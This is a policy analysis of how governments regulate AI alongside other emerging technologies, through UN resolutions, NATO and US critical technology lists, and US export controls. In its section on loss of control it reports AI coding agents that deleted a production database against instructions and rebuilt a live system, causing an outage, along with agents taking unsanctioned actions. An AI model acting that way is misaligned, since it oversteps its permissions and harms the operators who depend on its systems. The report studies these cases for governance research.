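# The cost of regulating AI as one of many emerging technologies

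## What does it mean to regulate AI as one emerging technology among many?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) partly through laws and bodies made for AI alone, and partly through instruments that also cover quantum computing, biotechnology, drones and other new technologies. A typical example of the shared kind is a 2023 counter-terrorism resolution in which the UN General Assembly called on all member states to "consider additional measures" against terrorist use of new and emerging technologies, including AI, 3D printing, virtual assets (such as cryptocurrencies), unmanned aircraft and weaponised commercial drones. The resolution puts no duty on the companies that build AI, and a state can comply by considering measures without adopting any. It is concerned with harm that terrorists cause on purpose, so it treats AI, like 3D printing, as a tool they could use.

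A common framework is one law, list, strategy or resolution that covers AI together with other technologies. An AI-specific framework is a law, rule or body made for AI alone, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Technology-neutral rules belong to neither group, because they govern an activity or a harm regardless of the technology used. Fraud law, for example, applies to someone who cheats with a chatbot just as it applies to someone who cheats with a forged letter. These rules complicate any comparison, since ordinary law may still cover a risk that a list of technologies omits.

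Officials who regulate AI under a framework shared with other emerging technologies may overlook the risks that only the most capable AI carries, or address them late. Whether that happens depends first on what the category of emerging technologies includes.

### What makes a technology "emerging"

"Emerging technologies" is a policy label for new, fast-growing technologies whose effects are still uncertain. It has no agreed membership. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, tried to give it a firm meaning. They started from some 2,200 publications, worked down to twelve studies that offered a definition, and drew five attributes from them:

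- **Radical novelty.** The technology works on a new principle, or people put an old one to a new use. Wireless began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves and became radically new again when it carried voices.
- **Relatively fast growth.** Researchers, funding, patents or products multiply faster than for other technologies in the same field.
- **Coherence.** A community forms around the technology, stays together and separates from its parent fields.
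- **Prominent impact.** The technology can change a whole economy, or one domain deeply, as a new diagnostic test can change the treatment of a single disease.
- **Uncertainty and ambiguity.** Most of the impact lies ahead. People cannot put probabilities on the outcomes, and they disagree about what the technology is for.

The twelve studies agreed on less than this list suggests, since nine mentioned impact and only two mentioned radical novelty. Rotolo and colleagues also treat emergence as a phase. A technology starts out very novel and slow-growing, then grows quickly. It stabilizes as its novelty fades and its effects become better known, and it then no longer counts as emerging, however important it is.

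Officials who draw up lists of technologies use different criteria. *Critical Technology*, a collection of definitions from Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, shows that governments choose "critical" technologies by national capability, security and strategic dependence, and that they share no uniform standard. The security researcher Lindsay Rand, in *"Emerging Technologies" Is in Vogue… but Also Vague*, quotes a 2018 definition from the US Department of Homeland Security that is broad enough to include rifles: "any technology that augments or hinders military, intelligence, or other security activities." Other official definitions are closer to the academic one. A 2016 definition from the US Government Accountability Office, reproduced in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Emerging Technology*, requires novelty (or a new application), disruptive potential, and risks and benefits that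 are not yet fully known.

A place on an official list shows that a government thinks a technology matters, but not that the listed technologies share a kind of risk. Rotolo and colleagues warn that even labels as narrow as "nanotechnology" and "synthetic biology" often bundle things that analysts might better treat separately, because they differ in their technical difficulties, the people involved, their applications and their uncertainties. A label that covers both AI and 3D printing bundles far more. This is a reason to suspect that regulating them together causes problems, but not evidence that it does, because very different technologies can still need the same rule.

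### Four kinds of common framework

Common frameworks do different jobs, and an omission that would be serious in one can be harmless in another.

Priority lists tell ministries and funders where to put money and attention, but they do not bind companies. *How Nations Prioritize Critical Technologies*, a survey by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, found 112 lists that governments and other organisations in the United States, China and allied countries had published or updated since 2022. AI has become more prominent in the US lists, where AI applications rose from 12 percent of mentions in 2022 to 22 percent in 2024. The best-known example is the US government's critical and emerging technologies (CET) list. The White House cut it from 18 categories to 14 in its latest revision, according to CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national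 security*.

Governments use control lists to restrict trade, naming items that a company may not export without a licence. Exporters must be able to tell whether their products are on the list, so a useful entry needs technical detail that a priority list doesn't need. For AI, the item might be a chip or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it.

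When a foreign buyer wants a stake in a company that works on a technology on an investment screening list, the government can examine the deal, attach conditions or stop it. This screening does not apply when a domestic company trains a dangerous model with domestic money.

Political resolutions, like the General Assembly's, record what states have agreed to ask of one another. They influence diplomacy and what UN bodies work on, but regulators don't issue fines under them.

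These purposes differ even within one government. The Institute for Manufacturing notes that research policy covers a technology while its basic science is still uncertain, and industrial policy covers it once it looks feasible. Trade policy deals with future dependence on other countries. The offices responsible can agree that AI is important and still want different things done about it. None of these purposes appears to be keeping AI systems under human control.

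### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The EU AI Act defines general-purpose models as those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. To define "frontier", legislators have looked for a quantity they can measure. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Regulators use the number of operations, called training compute, as a stand-in for what the model can do.

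Schwab and colleagues also give the main reason for treating such models separately, which is that a model's dangerous capabilities develop during training and pass to every product that companies build on it. Because one model serves many purposes, an inspector who looks at a single application will not see these capabilities.

Two kinds of harm can follow: misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses the technology to do damage, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by the source of the threat, which is a person using a tool in misuse and the AI system itself, acting outside human direction, in loss of control. Loss of control may therefore involve no one with bad intentions.

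The term stretches a long way, though. As Bollinger and colleagues point out, it can cover a chatbot that gets around one of its safeguards, and also a superintelligent system that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the world. No sensible government would answer both in the same way. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, therefore split it by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then placed the 12 along two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it unfolds. From this they derived three degrees:

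- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. Human extinction is the standard example.

Stix and colleagues set the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They started from a 2011 US risk assessment, in which a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event at $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation.

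The categories are more useful than the numbers behind them. Stix and colleagues used a single estimate of economic damage for both axes of their graph, so no event on it can be severe but brief, or mild but persistent. The cheapest of the twelve scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so the lowest category has no scenario with a cost estimate, even though known incidents are easiest to find there. Stix and colleagues mention one in which a coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

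Whether that event counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, which arguably describes the deleted database incident. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by a large international panel, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and in this case there was one. A framework can therefore cover loss of control under one definition but not the other.

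Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object to the whole approach, complaining that people who write about losing control rarely define it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control over things they care about, such as a working food supply or a functioning court, without any AI gaining it. For example, courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can sift have lost some control, even though every machine involved would switch off on request. Chin and colleagues conclude that such losses have been possible for a long time and don't require anything close to superintelligence.

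If the broad definition of loss of control is right, the ordinary law of evidence is a defence against it, and so are many other rules that never mention AI. Frameworks that cover AI together with drones and virtual assets would then look better than their critics allow. But legislators who wrote the term into AI rules have mostly meant it more narrowly, as losing the ability to correct, interrupt or shut down a system, and that definition is a harder test for a shared framework.

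The word "autonomy" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. Weapon autonomy is a weapon's ability to select and attack targets without further human action. It doesn't require general intelligence, since a weapon that fires at any radar signal it detects is autonomous in this sense. Agent autonomy is an AI system's ability to pursue a task over many steps without human direction, as a coding agent does. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug in December 2025, tried to fix it by deleting and rebuilding the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. Schwab and colleagues record that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported nineteen events in which agents under test took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. "Control" is ambiguous in the same way. Stix and colleagues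 found that "loss of control" in defence documents can mean that an adversary has gained control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon. A diplomatic text that repeatedly mentions "autonomy" and "human control" therefore may not address AI agents that ignore their operators.

### How to tell whether a common framework has a cost

Four questions make such different instruments comparable.

1. **What does it treat as the source of harm?** It may be a terrorist, a rival state, a careless company or the AI system's own behaviour. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, the EU among them, and found that prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.
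2. **What event triggers a duty?** A shipment, a company purchase, a training run above a threshold and an accident are all possible triggers. Some frameworks have none. A duty that begins only after the damage is of little use against harm that people cannot reverse.
3. **Who bears the duty?** For loss of control the developer matters most, since it trains the model and can change it. In the twenty jurisdictions, duties mostly fall on others: the businesses that deploy AI, those that buy it, online platforms and firms already under supervision.
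4. **Can its AI provisions be changed without reopening the rest?** If not, a quarrel about something else can hold up an update on AI.

The General Assembly's paragraph does poorly on all four questions if the concern is loss of control. It treats a terrorist as the source of harm, specifies no event that triggers action, and places any duty on states. On the fourth question, *A House Divided* (Saul, 2026) recounts how states tried to rewrite the whole resolution in 2026, disagreed over human rights and other matters, and kept the 2023 text without substantive change. The next review is due in 2029. California's Senate Bill 53 answers the first three questions differently. It requires frontier developers to identify and report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control, as Stix and colleagues note.

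The cost of a common framework is what it misses or delays that an AI-specific one would have caught. To show such a cost, one has to show that the same government (or the same group of states), at the same time and under the same political pressures, would have dealt with the risk if it had been writing about AI alone. Comparing the UN text with the Californian law therefore doesn't establish that the UN text has a cost, or how large it is, because a state legislature is too different from a group of 193 quarrelling governments.

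Governments may have omitted a risk for other reasons. They may have had other aims for AI policy. Schwab and colleagues observe that much of it seeks a fair share of the benefits, through computing power, skills and local-language tools, and that for many governments this is the more pressing half of the question. Governments may also have left the risk to another law, or written before the risk had a name. Most of the works that Stix and colleagues reviewed never use the term "loss of control", probably because it is so new. If the AI policies of 2018 also left it out, there is hardly reason to single out an export statute from that year for doing the same.

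The survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. It records confirmed absences as carefully as rules, which is the right way to establish that a gap exists. Only 22 percent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI are in binding law, and four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates older than general-purpose AI. Perhaps protection is weak because governments gave a new problem to old institutions. Or perhaps governments did not want to bind anyone, and using old institutions was an easy way to appear active. The figures are consistent with both explanations, but an AI-specific framework would have done better only if the first is correct.

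Better evidence would come from a government that regulated the same risk under both an AI-specific law and a shared framework in the same years, from an incident that triggered a duty under one kind of rule but not the other, or from a drafting record in which a dispute over another subject blocked a provision on AI. Such evidence would still show only the drawbacks of a shared framework, which may also cover dangers that a law for AI alone would miss, such as those that arise from combining AI with biotechnology. The drafting record of the 2026 UN review comes close to the last kind of evidence, because some states wanted new language on AI and the wider dispute blocked it. But the proposals that Saul describes were about fighting terrorism and did not include loss of control. The shared text may well have delayed action on AI-assisted terrorism until 2029 without delaying any on loss of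 control.

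## How do national security strategies list AI, and why?

NATO and the United States started listing AI alongside other new technologies within a year of each other. In December 2019 NATO's leaders agreed on a roadmap for what the alliance calls emerging and disruptive technologies. It covered seven areas: AI, data, autonomy, space, quantum technologies, hypersonic technologies (missiles and aircraft flying at more than five times the speed of sound), and biotechnology together with human enhancement. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), the roadmap was meant to structure the alliance's work and help members consider what these technologies meant for deterrence and defence.

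In February 2022 defence ministers added two areas to NATO's list, one for new materials and manufacturing and one for energy and propulsion. A year later they added next-generation communications networks and removed data, because work on data was by then part of NATO's other activities. The list now has nine areas, including AI.

The first US list came out in October 2020 as an annex to the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). It listed 20 areas alphabetically. AI was a single line with no description, between agricultural technologies and autonomous systems. Government departments had proposed the areas as priorities for their own missions, and a technology qualified if it was critical, or might become critical, to the country's military, intelligence or economic advantage.

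The 2020 strategy also called for the United States to lead in the listed technologies of highest priority, work as an equal with its allies in other important ones, and manage risk in the rest, which had either already spread worldwide or were too immature to judge. The White House published no ranking, but its accompanying statement listed AI first among the fields in which the country wanted to protect its "competitive edge".

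Three revisions followed. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, first divided AI into subfields in its *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022). Its *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) added more subfields. The current list is an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026).

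| Date of list | Areas | AI subfields | Subfields on AI safety, security or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 20 | None | None |
| February 2022 | 19 | 7 | Safe and/or secure AI |
| February 2024 | 18 | 10 | AI assurance and assessment techniques; technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use |
| August 2026 | 14 | 12 | Interpretability and control; adversarial robustness and AI security; autonomous agent identification and authentication |

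The White House has updated the list later than planned. In 2020 it planned annual updates, but the first took 16 months. By 2024 the official interval was two years at most, but the next update took 30 months. These are long gaps for a field that changes as fast as AI. The list first included foundation models, the large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses, in February 2024, about 15 months after the release of ChatGPT. It did not include AI agents until August 2026. The other technologies on the list probably did not cause the delay, though. The 2026 revision followed a change of administration, and a list of AI technologies alone would have depended on the same officials.

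### What other governments' strategies contained

Researchers at CNTR, a German research cluster on arms control, compared 19 national security strategies that 12 governments published between 2016 and 2023 in CNTR Monitor's *A Global Perspective on New Military Technologies in National Security Strategies* (2024). Eight of the governments belong to NATO (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Poland, Belgium and the Netherlands), and the other four are Russia, Japan, South Korea and Pakistan. The researchers wanted as varied a sample as possible but needed texts in English or another language they could read, which ruled out China.

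The scheme of technologies was drawn up in advance, tried out on the texts, and extended over several rounds. The final version had 18 categories and 159 subcategories. AI was a subcategory of computing, alongside cybersecurity, offensive cyber operations, data science and high-performance computing.

All 12 governments mentioned computing. AI accounted for 17.6 percent of those mentions, behind cybersecurity and defence (20.8 percent) and slightly ahead of offensive cyber operations (15.7 percent). The researchers called AI a buzzword in these documents and found the mentions "interestingly vague" about specific uses. France gave AI a fairly small part in its military aims. The British strategies of 2021 and 2023 gave examples of digital technologies in just one place, where they listed AI with quantum technologies and synthetic biology. But half of all mentions of quantum technology were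 equally generic.

These results describe the years before governments had much experience with frontier AI, so they are best read as history. They also don't show whether any of the 19 strategies dealt with loss of control, because the scheme sorted mentions by technology and not by the kind of harm a government feared. The next edition, PEASEC's *CNTR Monitor 2025* (2025), made AI its main topic and concentrated on military planning, dual-use risks in fields such as biotechnology, and the use of AI to verify arms control agreements.

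Judging a government by its top strategy is also difficult because a danger missing from that document may well appear in another. The CNTR researchers point out that Britain has separate strategies for defence science and technology, where one would expect to find the detail. The UK Government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) likewise draws on a defence review, a resilience strategy, industrial and trade strategies and several other pieces of work.

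### Why governments keep one list

Most of the reasons for a single list are practical, and have little to do with what the technologies are like.

One reason national security strategies list AI alongside other technologies is that departments can agree on such a list. The 2022 US list took a year to write. Experts from 18 departments, agencies and White House offices identified the subfields that their organisations thought might be critical, and the National Science and Technology Council presented the result as a consensus. The Departments of Agriculture and Energy can both sign a list made this way because neither has to give up an entry to make room for the other. The council also warned readers not to treat the list as a priority list for policy or funding, which presumably made agreement easier.

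Another reason is to secure money and new offices. In Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Studies and Its Vocabulary* (2026), Tahir Mahmood Azad, a specialist in nuclear politics and missile technology, describes the label "emerging" as a budgetary and bureaucratic device that lets officials justify new organisations, programmes and funds for a technology. Two of his examples, NATO's start-up accelerator, DIANA, and its €1 billion venture capital fund, serve the whole range of listed technologies. Two others, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and Britain's Defence AI Centre, work mainly or wholly on AI, so a shared label can also help fund a specialised institution.

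A common list also helps hold a coalition together. According to C4ISRNET's *Artificial intelligence leads NATO's new strategy for emerging and disruptive tech*, the main goal of NATO's 2021 strategy was interoperability, meaning that allied forces can still work together as each adopts new technology. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, argues that NATO, the EU and like-minded countries risk falling permanently behind without a common approach. However, the CNTR Monitor researchers found that the national strategies of the NATO members in their sample did not share one set of technological preferences, and that US priorities resembled Russia's more than Germany's.

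The United States also has a legal reason. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires a single strategy on "economic security, science, research, and innovation" after each new national security strategy, and the White House wrote one.

NATO adopts a separate strategy for each technology on its list in turn, and it began with AI. This suggests that the shared framework did not hold AI back, since a delay would be expected to show there. David van Weel, then the NATO official in charge of the subject, told C4ISRNET in 2021 that data and AI were the first technologies the alliance would "pick up with speed". NATO adopted its AI strategy that October, two years before its quantum strategy. Strategies for biotechnology and communications networks followed in April 2024 and June 2026, and by then NATO had revised the AI strategy once.

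The AI strategy includes six principles of responsible use. One is governability, which in defence usage means that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is close to the narrow definition of keeping control, and it came out of a common framework within two years. However, the strategy guides what allied armed forces do with AI and does not cover a company that trains a frontier model for the civilian market.

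### Does the label postpone hard questions?

Azad argues that calling a technology "emerging" places it in the future, which lets officials present the existing rules on arms control, exports and the conduct of war as needing only small adjustments. Meanwhile, armies are already using the technology. Russia has fired hypersonic missiles at Ukraine, yet NATO still classifies hypersonic systems as emerging. Azad makes the same point about AI, citing AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine and Gaza. He thinks the habit has done real harm, above all in the ten years that diplomats have spent debating definitions of autonomous weapons while the weapons went into service.

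Azad's evidence shows that the label and the delay occur together, but not that one causes the other. States that don't want to restrict a weapon have stronger reasons than its label. The evidence from hypersonic weapons is also mixed. Azad notes that officials have called an American hypersonic strike weapon "emerging" for more than a decade while Russia and China fielded comparable systems. But he also notes that foreign hypersonic weapons led the US Missile Defense Agency to make procurement decisions worth billions of dollars. The label didn't prevent those decisions. It also didn't stop the US government from restricting exports of advanced AI chips in 2022, when AI had been on its list for two years.

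As a remedy, Azad proposes sorting technologies by how close they are to active use, how far they serve both civilian and military purposes, and how much they shift the balance of power. The mix of civilian and military use then indicates what kind of rule fits. Arms control treaties suit purpose-built weapons, export controls and norms suit technologies well established in both civilian and military use, and supply-chain rules suit civilian infrastructure.

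This would clear up a lot of confusion about hypersonic missiles, but it helps less with frontier AI. Azad still groups AI with biotechnology and quantum technology, in the middle of his scale. The export controls he assigns to this group don't address the risk that a company loses control of a model in its own data centre. His AI examples all concern military use or disinformation, so he had little reason to consider that risk.

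### The US strategy of August 2026

The White House released its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* on 18 August 2026, eight days before Azad's article appeared. It was the first White House document with that title since 1995 (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*). It is meant to support the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), which covers foreign policy in general. The 2025 document mentions AI five times, always as an American strength to preserve or as a field for investment. In the best-known passage, the White House says it wants US technology and standards, especially in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward".

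The 2026 strategy has much more on AI, and treats it in two ways.

The White House strategy first lists AI as a military technology for today. "AI and autonomy" is one of its three top priorities for the battlefield, along with undersea warfare and space. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* points out that the White House wants "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI. Azad's complaint doesn't apply to this part, because the strategy isn't putting AI off to the future here.

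Strategies also list AI as a technology that might change everything later. In a separate passage, the White House names AI, biotechnology and quantum technology as "potentially transformative" fields. It says that approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at all kinds of intellectual work, could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats".

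The strategy's wording could include loss of control. The entry on biotechnology mentions an adversary who develops engineered bioweapons, but the entry on AI mentions no adversary, so the threat could come from the AI system itself. However, the phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the strategy, and the proposed response suits a different danger, which is being surprised by someone else's breakthrough. The White House writes that resilience "cannot mean halting technological progress". The United States will instead protect itself by leading in all three fields, which makes such a surprise less likely.

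This reasoning is sound against a rival, but if the danger is an American system that its developers can no longer shut down, being ahead means meeting the danger first. A lead could still help, since a country that is well ahead has time to do safety research or to slow down near a dangerous threshold. The White House doesn't propose to use its lead in this way. Azad's point also has some merit here, because AI's own threats come up only in connection with a future AGI, although the UK AI Security Institute had published its report on unsanctioned action by AI agents just the month before.

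In the strategy, the White House accepts that rivals can sometimes agree to hold back, and that this can save American resources for higher priorities. Its examples are the bans on chemical and biological arms and the agreement to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. AI is not among them, but it isn't ruled out, because agencies are to keep assessing where to compete, where to deny an advantage to others and "where mutual restraint serves American interests". The examples are all weapons, though, and the stated benefit is that competitors gain no advantage, so a pause in AI development for fear of the technology itself would need a different justification.

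A table at the end of the strategy matches each technology to the needs it serves. The columns include undersea warfare, border security, nuclear deterrence, cyber defence, defence against biological weapons, and leadership in transformative technologies. No column covers harm that a technology causes by itself. An official who used the table to decide what AI research to fund would find many military and homeland-defence missions, but nothing about keeping AI under control.

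Two White House offices are to coordinate more detailed strategies or plans for the technologies on the list. These should explain how the United States can advance the overall strategy in each field and account for competitors' moves. Separate plans would let officials revise the AI part without reopening the other thirteen, which would remove one of the usual drawbacks of a common framework. But the instructions for the plans are about competition and set no deadline.

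### What changed on AI safety between 2024 and 2026

The official lists don't define their entries, so the pairing below is approximate.

| February 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sensory perception and recognition | Perception, recognition, and sensor fusion |
| Planning, reasoning, and decision making | Planning, reasoning, and decision-making |
| Foundation models | Foundation models, including large language, multimodal, and world systems |
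| Generative AI systems, multimodal and large language models | Now part of the entry on foundation models |
| Technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use | Interpretability and control; adversarial robustness and AI security |
| AI assurance and assessment techniques | No entry |
| Synthetic data approaches for training, tuning, and testing | No entry |
| Machine learning | No separate entry |
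| Deep learning | No separate entry |
| Reinforcement learning | No separate entry |
| Not under AI, but mostly covered by a separate area for autonomous systems and robotics | Autonomous command and control; autonomous systems in five domains, cyber among them; robotics and embodied intelligence |
| No entry under AI | Multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence; autonomous agent identification and authentication; techniques for next-generation AI, such as continual learning; distributed and privacy-preserving machine learning |

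Some of the growth comes from the White House merging AI with autonomous systems, which had been a separate area since 2020, so drones and robots now share a heading with language models. This makes the old confusion between weapon autonomy and agent autonomy more likely. The combined area's subfields include both "autonomous command and control", which belongs to warfare, and "autonomous agent identification", which could refer to software agents that book flights or write code.

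The AI entries no longer mention "safety", "trust", "responsible use" or "assurance", which covers methods for testing whether a system does what it should. The terms that replaced them, "interpretability" and "control", are narrower and more technical. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. In AI safety research, "control" refers to methods that keep a system within limits even if it tries to get around them. Engineers also use the word for steering a machine, but the safety meaning is more likely here because the word appears next to "interpretability".

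This probably helps with loss of control, because no earlier US list had an entry so close to the problem. The entry on identifying and authenticating agents is also relevant, because people can't stop a misbehaving agent if they can't tell which one it is. Removing assurance is a loss, since a government that wanted to approve or reject models before release would first need good tests. The White House describes the subfields as illustrations of each area's scope, though, so agencies can still fund research on testing.

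In 2022 the National Science and Technology Council explained that its list left out aims that cut across all the technologies, such as responsible development, because it concentrated on core technologies. A risk could plausibly be left out of a common framework this way, since safety matters for every technology and so may not be listed under any of them. But the council made an exception for AI, the only one of the 19 areas with an entry for its own safety.

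### What a place on the list does

The earlier lists had very little direct effect. According to the National Science and Technology Council, agencies "may consult" the list when they plan research, compete for foreign talent or protect sensitive technology from theft and misuse. The 2026 version is firmer, saying that agencies should devote part of their research and development to keeping the United States ahead in every listed area and should give priority to national security uses. The White House also wants faster ways to fund research in these areas, short prize competitions, and more scholarships for students who study them.

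Interpretability researchers could benefit from this, because federal money is supposed to go where companies have too little commercial reason to invest, and parts of safety research may fit that description. How much they receive depends on the agencies, which also keep their own lists. INSS's *Strategic Insights* reports that the Pentagon chose six priority technologies in November 2025, including "applied artificial intelligence". A department that follows this shorter list will fund uses of AI before ways to control it.

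The 2026 strategy does not require AI developers to test models, report incidents or keep systems under human control. It describes companies mainly as partners and suppliers. The closest thing to a safety mechanism is a planned centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which operators of critical infrastructure would share information about threats to AI security. Much of the strategy favours fewer duties. Agencies are to remove burdensome rules, make more use of national security waivers, including for testing, and accept more technical risk. American officials are to shape standards abroad "in ways that enable rather than hinder U.S. competitiveness". The White House adds that deregulation should protect safety and security, but does not explain how.

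A list can have legal consequences when other legal measures use it. The strategy calls for wider screening of foreign investment in critical technology and more limits on American investment in Chinese technology companies. Both measures bind private firms, but only for cross-border investment.

A document on AI alone from the same administration suggests that the breadth of the list doesn't explain the missing duties. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on interpretability, control and robustness, and the 2026 subfields are described in nearly the same words. Like the list, the plan treats the subject as a matter of research funding and places no obligation on developers.

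## What did export law for emerging technologies do about AI?

Export controls bind companies, unlike most of the lists in national security strategies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the US government to identify emerging technologies essential to national security and to control their export. AI was among the first candidates. By the government's count, the process had produced 47 controls by late 2026. Only one, a narrow rule on software for analysing satellite images, concerned AI, and it expired in January 2023.

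### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a Commerce Control List of goods, software and technical information, most of which have both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a code and a technical description. A company that wants to export a product checks whether it matches an entry, and then whether that entry requires a licence for the destination country and customer. If so, the company applies for one, and officials can approve or refuse the export. Most commercial goods match no entry, and companies can usually ship them without a licence, except to embargoed countries or blacklisted customers, or for forbidden uses.

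Showing controlled source code to a foreign employee inside the United States also counts as an export and may need a licence. *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the example of an engineer on a work visa who writes controlled software. The employer would need a licence to show the engineer their own source code. A broad control on AI would therefore disrupt any American laboratory that employs many foreign researchers.

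The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technologies* explains that export controls exempt published work and technology that comes out of fundamental research. A control on AI methods would therefore not cover whatever researchers had already put online.

### What Section 1758 requires

Section 1758 of the 2018 act deals with "emerging and foundational technologies". The president must run a permanent process, together with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, to identify those that are essential to national security and that existing control lists don't cover. The law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational", though officials have generally used "foundational" for mature technologies already in production. The officials must take three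 things into account:

1. how far other countries have developed the technology;
2. how a control would affect its development in the United States;
3. how well a control would keep it from spreading to other countries.

After the public has had a chance to comment, the Commerce Department must impose an export control. It must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including China, which is under a US arms embargo.

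The State Department must also propose a control on each technology to the relevant multilateral regime, a voluntary group of supplier countries that agree on a common control list. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, and the Australia Group covers items useful for chemical and biological weapons. If the regime hasn't adopted the control after three years, American officials may decide to keep it unilaterally.

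The Section 1758 process was never likely to deal with loss of control, because its criteria are about foreign competition and the spread of technology, and the duty to get a licence falls on exporters, not on companies that train and run a model at home. It is therefore a better test of the narrower question of whether, for the security purposes Congress had in mind, AI received less attention in a shared process than it would have received alone.

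### AI as one of fourteen categories

In November 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public which emerging technologies it should control. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 categories, among them biotechnology, quantum technology, 3D printing, hypersonics and brain-computer interfaces. "Artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning technology", the second category, had eleven examples, more than any other. They included neural networks, reinforcement learning, machine translation, game playing, deepfakes, AI cloud technologies and AI chips.

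The bureau asked for help in finding specific technologies within each category, rather than proposing to control everything in them, and it asked how to define "emerging". It suggested that a technology might be essential to national security because it had uses in weapons, intelligence collection or terrorism, or because it gave the United States a military advantage. Its examples did not include harm from a technology that its own makers could not control.

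The public sent 246 comments. No control on AI as a category followed, and neither did a final list of emerging technologies.

### The satellite-imagery control of January 2020

The first American export control written explicitly for a kind of AI software came in January 2020. It applied to software for training a neural network to analyse geospatial images, such as satellite pictures, and point clouds, which are three-dimensional maps made of many measured points. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) set out four features, and a product had to have all of them:

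1. The software has a graphical interface in which a user can pick out an object, such as a vehicle or a house, to create examples for training.
2. It evens out differences in size, colour and rotation between those examples.
3. It trains a neural network to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the same kind of object in other images.

Companies needed a licence to export such software to any country except Canada. The rule did not cover the know-how for building the software, or hardware that used it.

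Even this narrow definition was unclear in places. Akin Gump pointed out that the bureau had not defined "geospatial". The word might cover only images from satellites and surveillance aircraft, or also laser scanners in cars, security cameras on buildings and phone panoramas. One of the four features also included matching "rotational patterns". If this meant recognising an object from different angles, ordinary image-recognition software might do it too.

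The bureau imposed this control through 0Y521, a temporary category from 2012 for items that officials want to restrict before a permanent entry exists, rather than through Section 1758. The Defense and State Departments have to agree, but the control can take effect at once. Akin Gump suspected that the bureau chose this route for speed, since Section 1758 seemed to require a proposal and public comment first. The older route was also a common framework, open to any emerging technology.

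A 0Y521 control lasts one year. The bureau can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed it to a multilateral regime. The United States took its proposal to Wassenaar in 2020, but the pandemic kept the members from formally meeting that year and limited their discussions the next, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The members never reached consensus. The head of the bureau could have kept the control beyond the third year by finding that doing so was in the national interest. The control lapsed instead, and the software went back to the class of goods that companies can usually export without a licence.

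The 2020 rule did not cite Section 1758. When the bureau extended the control in 2022, it called its actions "consistent with" that section, and it now counts the software among its Section 1758 controls. Without this relabelling, there would be no AI controls under Section 1758.

### The criticism of 2021

By 2021 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, had criticized the slow pace. In *Unfinished Business*, Emma Rafaelof (2021), one of its policy analysts, wrote that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities" because it had not completed lists of emerging and foundational technologies. The expert committee meant to help had first met under its new mandate in May 2020, 21 months after the law passed, and had met only twice since.

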